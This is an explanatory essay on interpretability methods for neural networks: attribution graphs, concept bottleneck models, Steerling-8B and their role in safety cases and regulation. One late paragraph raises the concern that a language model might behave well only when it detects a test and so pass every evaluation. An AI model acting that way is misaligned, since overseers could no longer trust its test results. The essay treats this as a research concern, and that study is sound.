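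### Attribution graphs

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, so researchers at Anthropic build a more readable copy of the model, trace the steps in the copy, and test them in the original. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of features that are mostly off, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the input to one MLP layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

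The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When it replaced the MLP layers in a copy of the model, the copy's top choice for the next word piece matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in and freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original. The copy now gives exactly the original's output for that prompt. This match is built in, so it is no evidence that the two work in the same way. What freezing buys is simplicity, because the input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, word pieces and errors:

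contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows from the prompt to the output. Most graphs need heavy pruning to be readable. The errors appear as unexplained nodes. In one representative graph, features rather than errors accounted for 61% of the influence that reached the output, or 80% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly explained paths.

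Others have since built similar tools. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, reports about 80% and 95% on the same two measures for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the models and prompts differ. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the idea to the image generator FLUX.1. Replacing all 32 MLP blocks preserved the images' composition and style but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges.

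Freezing attention leaves a large gap in what the graphs explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features marking B as the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified B as correct, because that step ran through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as interactions between features.

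*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that two mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a copy's accuracy cannot show that its parts correspond to anything in the original. The causal evidence comes from changing a feature and measuring the effect on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph showed one path that computed the last digit from 6 and 9, and others that estimated the approximate total. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

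Tests like this one support the broad outline of a graph better than its details. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, set them to the negative of their normal values, kept attention frozen, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. In a more systematic check across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. When they made the same change in the copy and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, so the graphs are least reliable for effects that pass through many layers before reaching the output.

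## Can a network be built so that the link is explicit?

Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's steps in a copy because nobody had designed the original to be readable. The alternative is to build readable steps into the model before training. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that serious decisions in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare should rely on such models.

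### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that any separate explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. COMPAS, a commercial tool, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that depended on race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

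This reasoning is a valid objection to explanations that substitute for the whole model, but not to partial statements about it. "Without the bankruptcy, the model would have approved the loan" can be exactly true even though it leaves most of the model undescribed.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules, found by a program called CORELS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs over 130 entries per person. A 22-year-old with two prior offences can see from the list that one fewer offence would have changed the prediction.

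Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. If many different models fit the data about equally well, which is called the Rashomon effect, at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin also suggests a law that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. But the evidence for equal accuracy is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so a short rule about one would be useless. For images and language, a person or a model still has to turn the raw input into meaningful features, and in 2012 learned features beat designed ones by a wide margin.

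Rudin accepts that image models have to construct such features, and offers prototype networks as a readable way to use them. To recognise a clay-coloured sparrow, the network compares parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical head or throat, and adds up the weighted similarities. It does compute its answer from this sum, but it also learns what counts as similar, so a user who sees two matching throats can't tell whether the match depends on colour, texture or the blur behind the bird.

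### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, put named properties in the middle of a network. One part, g, predicts a list of concepts from the input. Another part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts and receives nothing else:

input x → predicted concepts ĉ = g(x) → output ŷ = f(ĉ)

Training needs examples in which people have labelled both the answer and the concepts. In the joint version, the network minimises

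loss = error in the answer + λ × total error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The sequential version trains g first and then trains f on its predictions. The independent version trains f on the true concept labels, although f still receives g's predictions in use.

Suppose a pedestrian detector has three concepts and a linear second step:

score = 2 × legs + 3 × head and shoulders − 4 × flat surface

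The detector reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds 1. For one photograph, g predicts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so the score is 1.8 + 2.4 − 0.4 = 3.8. Setting "legs" to 0 would lower the score by exactly 1.8, whatever the values of the other concepts. If an engineer sees that the "person" is a life-size poster and sets "flat surface" to 1, the score falls by 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, to 0.2, and the detector no longer reports a pedestrian. Tracing the score back to the concepts requires no attribution method, because the products of weights and concepts are as easy to sort as those in the 2005 detector. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply here because the user knows that f is linear.

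Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour, and on 36,369 knee X-rays graded for arthritis, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The second step was linear for the birds and a small neural network for the X-rays. With the network, editing one concept still has a definite effect, but the size of that effect depends on the other concepts.

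| Model | X-ray grading error | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (with a probe) |

The bottleneck made predictions less accurate on birds but not on X-rays. The last column shows that a linear probe on an ordinary network recovered the attributes much less accurately than a network trained to predict them.

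Koh and colleagues stress that these edits change a concept inside the model, not in the patient. Even if swelling helps to predict arthritis without causing it, correcting the model's mistaken value for swelling could make its arthritis grade more accurate.

### Leakage

The arithmetic is informative only to the extent that each name describes what its value measures. Suppose g gives "legs" a value of 0.9 when the person is on a zebra crossing and 0.6 elsewhere. With a cut-off of 0.5, both values count as "legs present", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. Yet the crossing adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the score under the name "legs". Researchers call this leakage, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classes it as a form of shortcut learning.

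Joint training can encourage leakage. With cross-entropy as the concept error, predicting 0.6 instead of 0.9 for visible legs raises that error by about 0.41. This adds the full 0.41 to the training loss if λ is 1, but only 0.004 if λ is 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds. Almost any improvement in the final answer then outweighs the added concept error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) warns that results depend heavily on λ. Some of the joint model's advantage over the independent one on birds may therefore come from information that the attribute names don't describe.

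Koh and colleagues cleaned the bird labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow photograph got the label "black wings". A network can therefore also score well on that concept by recognising a crow from its beak, even when the wings are out of sight.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that used the concept "young" to carry the name of a basketball team, which helped it to predict "male". A common definition compares how much information the predicted concept Ĉ and the true concept C carry about the answer Y:

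task leakage: I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test, shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still classifies well must be passing information through the concept layer in some other way. The paper's own model showed no sign of this, but LF-CBM, a design that needs no hand-made concept labels, leaked a lot of information through the exact values of its concept scores.

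Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the second step would remove the leak in the zebra-crossing example. Other leaks can remain, because g can still round doubtful cases in whichever direction helps the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* reports weaker leakage with binary concepts.

Some designs avoid the loss of accuracy by adding a side channel, often called a residual, that carries information from the input to the answer, bypassing the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this channel can reduce accuracy substantially. A side channel can also make leakage scores misleadingly low. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a model called ECBM. ECBM's score was so low because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

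### Steerling-8B

The largest attempt to apply these ideas to language is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs first released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. The results below are the company's own.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so the team made one. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, a program grouped the tags, and a language model named the groups, producing 33,732 concepts. A smaller network then labelled the roughly 11 billion passages of training text.

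Steerling's concept layer sits between the main network and the final layer, which scores every word piece that could fill a gap in the text. It splits the activations h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The named part is a sum of learned directions, one for each concept, multiplied by how active the concept is. The unnamed part works the same way, with 101,196 further concepts that have no labels. Because the final layer is linear, each concept makes a separate contribution to the score of word piece y:

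contribution of concept i = activation of i × (direction of i · final-layer weights for y)

Suppose a concept's direction adds 2.5 to the score for "doctor" at full strength. At an activation of 0.8, the concept contributes 2.0, so switching it off with everything else in the layer fixed lowers the score by exactly 2.0. Probabilities depend on differences between scores, so the effect on the probability of "doctor" also depends on what the concept contributes to other words. If it also contributes 2.0 to the score for "nurse", switching it off leaves the odds between the two words unchanged.

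### What exactness guarantees

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions. The attribution has to predict the effect of each one to within a tolerance ξ:

|observed change in score − predicted change in score| ≤ ξ

The interventions must also produce states that occurred in training. For edits to the concept layer, ξ is 0 because the layer only performs addition. The paper's definition of an inherently interpretable model further requires that the concepts be part of the computation, that their descriptions be accurate, and that they account for a stated share of the output. With leakage, a concept's contributions can be exactly right even though its description is wrong. The paper's example is a "sports" concept that secretly encodes gender.

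The three parts add up to h exactly because the residual is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the concepts from h. They would do so even if every concept had a random direction. Unless somebody intervenes, the final layer receives the same numbers as it would without the concept layer. The predicted effect of switching off a concept also assumes that the residual stays fixed, since recalculating it would cancel the change. A pseudonymous forum comment on the *Steerling-8B* release raised a related worry that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without giving the concepts any causal role.

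Training works against this by randomly dropping some of the residual and, for much of the run, replacing predicted concepts with the labelled ones, so the final layer has to learn to use the concepts. The exact sum doesn't show how well this worked, and experiments are needed to measure that.

Steerling is trained to fill in text in which a mask marker has replaced some of the words, so it has learned to treat the marker as a missing word. Masking an input word and rerunning the model is therefore a fair test of that word's effect on the output. Most image classifiers have no similar training that would teach them to treat a black image as missing input.

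The paper defines input attribution as the result of this test but calculates it with integrated gradients, which can give a different answer when either of two words would be enough to produce the output. Integrated gradients also follows a path from mask to word that passes through numerical blends of the two. The model was trained only on whole words and whole masks, although Madsen and colleagues describe these blends as states it was trained on.

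### How much passes through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 85% after the main training run, 88% after a second stage and 89% after instruction tuning. These figures count the named and unnamed concepts together:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

They therefore don't show how much of a prediction passes through named concepts. The unnamed concepts outnumber the named ones three to one and are trained to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out. Using absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the named part contributes 5, the unnamed part −4.9 and the residual 0.3, the formula gives the concepts a 97% share, although the residual supplies three-quarters of the final score of 0.4.

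Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) interprets some of the unnamed concepts, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode. These names come from studying the model after training, so they need the same checks as names given to a sparse autoencoder's latents.

Removing the residual would raise the figure to 100%. When the team tried this on a smaller model, its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31, and they kept the residual.

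### The cost in performance

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while the averages of six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2 to 67.3. Its average was about 11% below their mean, but Madsen and colleagues point out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. After instruction tuning, the gap was wider, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6 and five comparable models averaging about 45. These comparisons don't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer, because the models also differ in their data and design.

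In a better test, the company trained smaller models with and without the layer. It concludes that interpretability imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. It says the evidence spans three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets listed for the paired comparison range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these budgets.

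### Tests by intervention

In its main experiments, the team tested steering by adding a concept's direction to the activations in several layers and letting the model continue a text. Another language model then rated the result from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read. The first three rows are averages over 72 random concepts.

| Model and method | Concept expressed | Quality of text |
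|---|---|---|
| First stage, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| First stage, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| First stage, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering expressed the concept slightly more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. After the first stage, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The second stage included explicitly training the model to respond to steering, which improved both ratings.

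These results show that the concepts are useful controls. They are weaker evidence about how the model works without steering, because steering acts on layers before the concept layer and the model was trained to respond to it. A more direct test would switch off the concepts that contribute most on normal text and check whether the output loses only what their names describe. Outsiders can run such tests on the released model, but they can't repeat the training because Guide Labs did not publish the training code with it.

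### The step that is still learned

A concept layer lets an engineer check a model one concept at a time. Each concept has its own labels and error rate, and a person can correct a wrong value and see exactly how the model's output changes. With an ordinary network, the engineer can compare only the final answer with the truth.

But a deep network still computes the concepts. In Steerling-8B, 32 layers of learned processing come before the concept layer, and the labels that define the concepts came from another network. A language model rated the relevance of that network's labels on new text from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each concept, and in 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable idea. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters scored the automatic names higher on average than names written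 by people. The comparison supports the names as descriptions of word lists, but it doesn't establish what makes a concept active in a particular sentence.

High accuracy on each concept doesn't settle that question either, because, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, a model can predict concepts accurately from spurious correlations if the test data contain them too. A Covid-19 detector with a concept for "fluid in the lungs" could learn to predict it from the markers on the X-ray. Its second step would then rely on the wrong information, even if it combined the concepts correctly.

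In the pedestrian example, the arithmetic shows that the detector will ignore the poster only if "flat surface" rises above 0.8. The learned part of the network determines whether the score rises that high for a wet poster at night, so the engineer has to test that case.

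## What can explanations contribute to a safety case?

The result for the wet poster would go into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) treats safety cases as one kind of assurance case, a broader term that also covers arguments about security.

The top claim of a safety case has to be narrow enough to check. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the claim include the versions of the system and model, the conditions of use and the criteria for acceptable risk. For example, "On urban roads in daylight, version 4 detects pedestrians early enough for the car to stop" can be broken down into smaller claims about the camera, the network and the brakes, while "This detector is safe" is too vague. Each smaller claim needs evidence,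 such as test results, and an argument for why that evidence is enough.

### Tracing a hazard to code

For conventional software, much of the safety argument consists of tracing requirements to code. Under ISO 26262, as Salay and Czarnecki describe, engineers list the hazards, set a safety goal for each, and refine the goals into requirements for particular pieces of software. Suppose one requirement is that the brakes engage whenever the distance to an obstacle falls below the stopping distance. A reviewer can find the code that compares the two distances, check it against the requirement, and run tests on either side of the limit. If a line serves no requirement, the reviewer has reason to ask why it is there.

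The standard assumes that rigorous development makes dangerous errors rare enough, and it requires more rigour where the risk is greater. It doesn't focus on measuring how often software fails.

A learned pedestrian detector can't be traced from specification to code, for two reasons. Nobody can write a complete definition of a pedestrian, so a finite set of training photographs has to stand in for the specification. The detector also has no specific lines of code for recognizing a person in a wheelchair. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group that included Airbus, Renault and Thales, points out that data, rather than instructions, essentially determine what a learned component does.

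Salay and Czarnecki estimated the size of the problem by reviewing the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 and weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but people can't interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

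Testing hardly depends on understanding the model. Verification depends on it more because it includes walk-throughs and inspections, in which people read the design. A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has neither a specification nor an interpretable implementation, and the researchers give no figures for such a component.

Some of the proposed remedies don't need explanations. One is to require ordinary programming wherever a complete specification is possible, as it may be for "detect obstacles within 10 metres". Another is to write down whatever is known for certain. For example, a pedestrian is almost always less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, so when the network's classification is uncertain, a simple program can treat every object below that height as a pedestrian. The rule would cause needless caution around bins and signs, but an engineer can trace it to a requirement.

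### Choosing a model and checking why it passed

Two of Salay and Czarnecki's requirements depend on interpretability. One of them, MLMS1, requires developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case. This is milder than the ban Rudin suggested, because it allows justified exceptions.

It is hard to decide how accurate a model must be to do the job. In the bird experiment by Koh and colleagues, the best concept bottleneck model had a species error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. MLMS1 favours the bottleneck if the application can tolerate 20% errors, but only the standard network is acceptable if the limit is 18%. Developers therefore need to set the acceptable error rate before they compare models. Otherwise, they can justify almost any network by its slightly better accuracy.

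MLTE1 requires an analysis of test results "to validate the reason the test passed or failed". A detector might pass a test with a person on a zebra crossing because it responds to the stripes, and that pass would provide no assurance that it would detect the same person on a plain stretch of road.

Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations, which describe a model's actual reasoning, from justifications, which are learned descriptions of how a person might defend the answer. They accept only explanations as a basis for assurance. Yet for MLTE1 they suggest, among other things, having the model generate a description of its own reasoning, which could easily be a justification. For MLFS1, the requirement that features be causally related to the output, they suggest having an expert review LIME's scores. That review is too weak on its own because the scores depend heavily on the user's settings.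 A more direct way to meet MLTE1 is to remove the crossing from the photograph and run the test again.

### From a training flaw to an accident

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, shows where a wrong feature belongs in the argument. The model adapts a standard way of analysing failures, in which engineers trace how a fault spreads through a system. For the detector that responds to stripes, the chain would be:

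1. **Cause:** most pedestrians in the training photographs are on crossings.
2. **Insufficiency:** the trained network relies partly on stripes.
3. **Triggering condition:** a person steps into the road where there is no crossing.
4. **Error:** the network reports no pedestrian.
5. **Failure:** later processing doesn't correct the error, and the car doesn't brake.

In an excerpt from an analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton lists spurious correlations in the training data as a cause of false positives. As the stripes show, these correlations can also cause the detector to miss a pedestrian, which is usually more dangerous.

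The link between a learned feature and the output, which is the focus of attribution research, is only one step in Burton's causal chain from a flaw in development to an accident. A network may use thousands of features that nobody can name without any of them leading to harm. Even knowing exactly how crosswalk stripes affect the score is not enough to estimate the risk, which also depends on how often people cross elsewhere and whether another sensor would detect those people.

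Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories: measurements of the failure rate, tests for particular weaknesses in the model, safeguards during operation, and measures taken during design. Heat maps are in the second category, among "introspective measures". Burton notes that these don't necessarily measure properties that lead to errors, but they can increase confidence in other evidence and help engineers work out why the model failed on an input.

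Measuring the failure rate sounds more straightforward, but the result depends on the mix of test cases. Burton's condition for acceptable safety is, in simplified notation:

P(guarantee holds | assumptions hold) ≥ AC

The assumptions describe the conditions of use, the guarantee is what the detector must achieve under those conditions, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability of success. Suppose AC is 99%. In 10,000 test photographs, the detector fails on 9 of the 9,000 taken in daylight and on 50 of the 1,000 taken on wet nights. Its overall success rate is 99.41%, which is above AC. But if wet nights make up 30% of real encounters, the true rate is 0.7 × 99.9% + 0.3 × 95% = 98.43%, which is below AC.

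Because nobody can know the real mix of encounters perfectly, Burton argues that a better understanding of what causes errors and how they are distributed increases confidence in the estimate. If an explanation helps engineers establish that the failures on wet nights come from reflections, they can measure how common reflections are and collect more photographs that contain them.

### What the rules ask for

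ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. Burton had urged the committees working on such standards to adopt a causal model of safety, and ISO/PAS 8800 proposes one for tracing the sources of an AI system's shortcomings. Its introduction states that detailed requirements are not possible for such a wide range of uses and such fast-moving technology, and the document concentrates on principles for building a separate assurance argument for each project. A 2024 draft listed checks on feature selection, saliency maps and "interpretable latent features" in an informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements.

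In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), who all work for the chipmaker NVIDIA, read the standard more strictly. They point to clauses that require a safety analysis to identify the errors, faults and shortcomings in the chain from a triggering condition to dangerous behaviour. They interpret these clauses as requiring causal evidence in Pearl's sense, at the level of intervention or counterfactuals, but acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

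From this standard and three other publications, they derived 19 criteria and scored six methods, giving 2 points for each criterion met and 1 for each partly met. A structural causal model (a graph of causes with an equation for each variable) scored 8 out of 8 for identifying hazards, while the best non-causal method scored 3. SHAP failed the criterion requiring a directed chain because it produces a ranked list of features with no directed links between them.

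The scores depend only on the type of output, so a causal graph with all its arrows wrong would still get full marks, as Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge. They also class SHAP as purely associational, which is not true of the interventional version. But they are right that a list of scores can't replace an account of how a failure develops. The clauses they cite call for a causal account of failures, not of how every learned feature affects the output.

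European aviation guidance focuses mainly on usable information. The regulator, EASA (2026), describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. How much explanation they need depends on the safety and operational context. EASA's 2024 concept paper separates explanations for developers and investigators from those for people operating the system.

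EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its concept paper in June 2026. Both were still proposals in September 2026. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA plans a second proposal to link the general framework to existing aviation rules.

The EU AI Act also requires usable information. Under Article 13, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may over-rely on it, and override it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only a listed set of uses, so a rejected loan applicant could invoke it but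 a pedestrian whom a car failed to detect could not. None of these articles requires a developer to show which learned feature caused an output.

Articles 13 and 14 apply to cars and aircraft only indirectly. The Act leaves them to their own sectors' laws but requires future rules under those laws to take its requirements into account. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to this part of the Act.

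The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. The original text set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Caraker and colleagues argue that the instability of feature rankings is a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that providers must disclose under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). That item covers circumstances that affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. An unstable ranking doesn't make predictions less accurate, so the item fits poorly unless the ranking is part of the system's output. The next item, on risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, would be a better basis for their argument.

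In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles call for clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They therefore allow for a device whose logic nobody can explain. A separate provision of US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, however well it explains its answers.

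### One claim about a pedestrian detector

Suppose a safety case includes the claim "The detector does not rely on background." Taken literally, this may not even be desirable. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a detector could use context, for example by treating a figure in a shop window as a probable mannequin. A better claim is that changing the background never makes the detector miss a person in the road. Salay and Czarnecki call this kind of requirement an invariant, a change g to the input that must leave the output the same:

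F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

Here F is the detector, I is any photograph of a person in the road, and g replaces the background with another street.

A toy detector shows how far different kinds of evidence can support the claim:

score = 3p + max(0, c − 0.5)

Here p measures how visible the person is, c measures how much the background looks like a zebra crossing, and both range from 0 to 1. The detector reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds 2. The photograph under investigation has p = 1 and c = 0.4, so its score is 3.

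| Evidence | Result | What it supports | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map from integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0 | Person 3, crossing 0 | The crossing gets no credit for this score, relative to this baseline | Backgrounds with c above 0.5 |
| Controlled edit that raises c to 1 | Score rises to 3.5, answer unchanged | This edit doesn't change the answer for this photograph | Other edits, and people who are harder to see |
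| Held-out tests on clearly visible people | No misses | The detector works on similar people in similar places | Why it works, and whether it works elsewhere |
| Formal verification for p = 1 and every c from 0 to 1 | Score always between 3 and 3.5 | No value of c can change the answer when p = 1 | Other values of p, and whether c captures everything in the background |

All four results are favourable, but the claim is false. If a person is half hidden by a parked car and p = 0.6, the score without a crossing is 1.8, and the detector misses the person. With a full crossing (c = 1), the score is 2.3, and the detector reports a pedestrian. The background determines whether the detector reports a pedestrian whenever p is between 0.5 and about 0.67.

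An engineer could find this range from the formula, but a real network doesn't come with variables for "person" and "crossing", so each method has further problems on photographs. Heat maps are weak evidence of whether a feature matters. They can highlight marks that don't affect the output, as in the watermark experiments, and the toy example shows that a feature with a score of zero in one photograph can still matter in another.

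Controlled edits provide better evidence because they test the claim directly. But cutting out a person and pasting them onto a new street can leave a visible outline that the detector might respond to. Engineers can check for this by pasting the person back onto the original background, which should leave the detector's output unchanged, and by pasting in other objects of a similar size, which should not produce a detection.

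The number of edits also limits how strong the claim can be. If engineers insert randomly chosen backgrounds into 3,000 photographs and no detection disappears, they can be 95% confident that such failures occur in less than about 0.1% of cases, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To support a limit of one in a million, they would need about three million edits without a failure. Both limits apply only to photographs and backgrounds chosen in the same way.

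Held-out tests are useful if the new photographs don't share the suspected correlation between people and crossings. Photographs from another city won't help if pedestrians there also appear mostly on crossings. Engineers can instead compare the miss rates for people on and off crossings, matching the two groups for distance, lighting and how much of the person is visible.

Formal verification offers the strongest guarantee, but engineers have to define "background" in terms of pixels. Burton describes a common version, which proves that no change below a certain size to one input can produce a wrong answer. This covers slight noise, but not the replacement of a whole street. Engineers could instead let every pixel outside the person's outline take any value. That would cover every possible background, but also countless patterns that no camera will ever record, and the proof might fail because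 of one of them.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps only if they have different weaknesses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering shared causes of failure. If the heat maps, edits and tests all use photographs from one city, they may all miss the same problem.

The evidence could support the claim that, for clearly visible people on urban roads in daylight, replacing the background with one from a defined set causes the detector to miss them in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. This claim no longer mentions what the detector relies on. People who are half hidden need a separate safeguard, such as a comparison with radar, which Burton suggests for finding people the network has missed.

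### Validation or explanation

Some researchers conclude that safety should depend on validation rather than explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made this case for medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods can't reliably justify a decision about an individual patient, and that explanations may give clinicians false confidence. They recommend thorough validation, including on data from outside the institution that developed the model, and oppose making explanations a condition of clinical use. They still accept explanation methods as tools for developers and auditors looking for faults.

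In trials with clinicians, heat maps did not reliably help people catch a model's mistakes on individual decisions. A regulator who required a heat map with every diagnosis could therefore make a device look safer without improving its safety.

Burton argues that measured failure rates will usually not be enough for a safety case, because engineers can test only a small part of a complex environment and failures are unevenly spread across it. The three million edits illustrate this problem. Knowing what triggers a failure lets engineers focus their tests where failures are likely. Tests on outside data showed that DeGrave and colleagues' Covid-19 detectors were unreliable but did not show why.

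Barez and colleagues also raise the concern that, for advanced language models, safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against deception. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass any number of tests. Looking inside the network might reveal this, but they consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to detect such failures. For now, this concern strongly supports research on a model's internals but gives little reason to accept the results as primary evidence of safety.

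A driver overseeing an automated car has no time to study a heat map explaining the system's output before the car reaches a pedestrian. It is more useful for the driver to know that the camera is dirty or that the car has left the conditions its maker tested it in. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, alerts, override and recovery as parts of a workable human role. Most of these don't depend on knowing which learned feature caused an output.

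The case for causal explanations is stronger after an accident, when investigators have one failure to explain and time to study it. Priyadershi and colleagues tested how well existing methods explain such failures. They used a model that plans a car's path from camera images and 1,996 clips of real driving, to which they applied seven kinds of disturbance, including fog, rain and changes in brightness. In one clip, a change in brightness coincided with a 32-metre deviation in the planned path. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, and the learned causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause.

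SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of comparable failures. The causal model connected only three of the seven disturbances to the planned path, or four with a looser statistical threshold. Diagnosing the disturbance from its later effects gave the right answer 30.4% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common answer (30.8%).

The method that detected an effect for all seven disturbances was a simple comparison of the model's plans for clean and disturbed clips. Priyadershi and colleagues call this comparison correlational, but the researchers created the differences between the clips, so it is an intervention on the model's input. After a real accident, investigators could do much the same with the recorded camera images if the manufacturer had kept them and the exact version of the network. They could correct the brightness, run the network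 again and see whether it detects the pedestrian.
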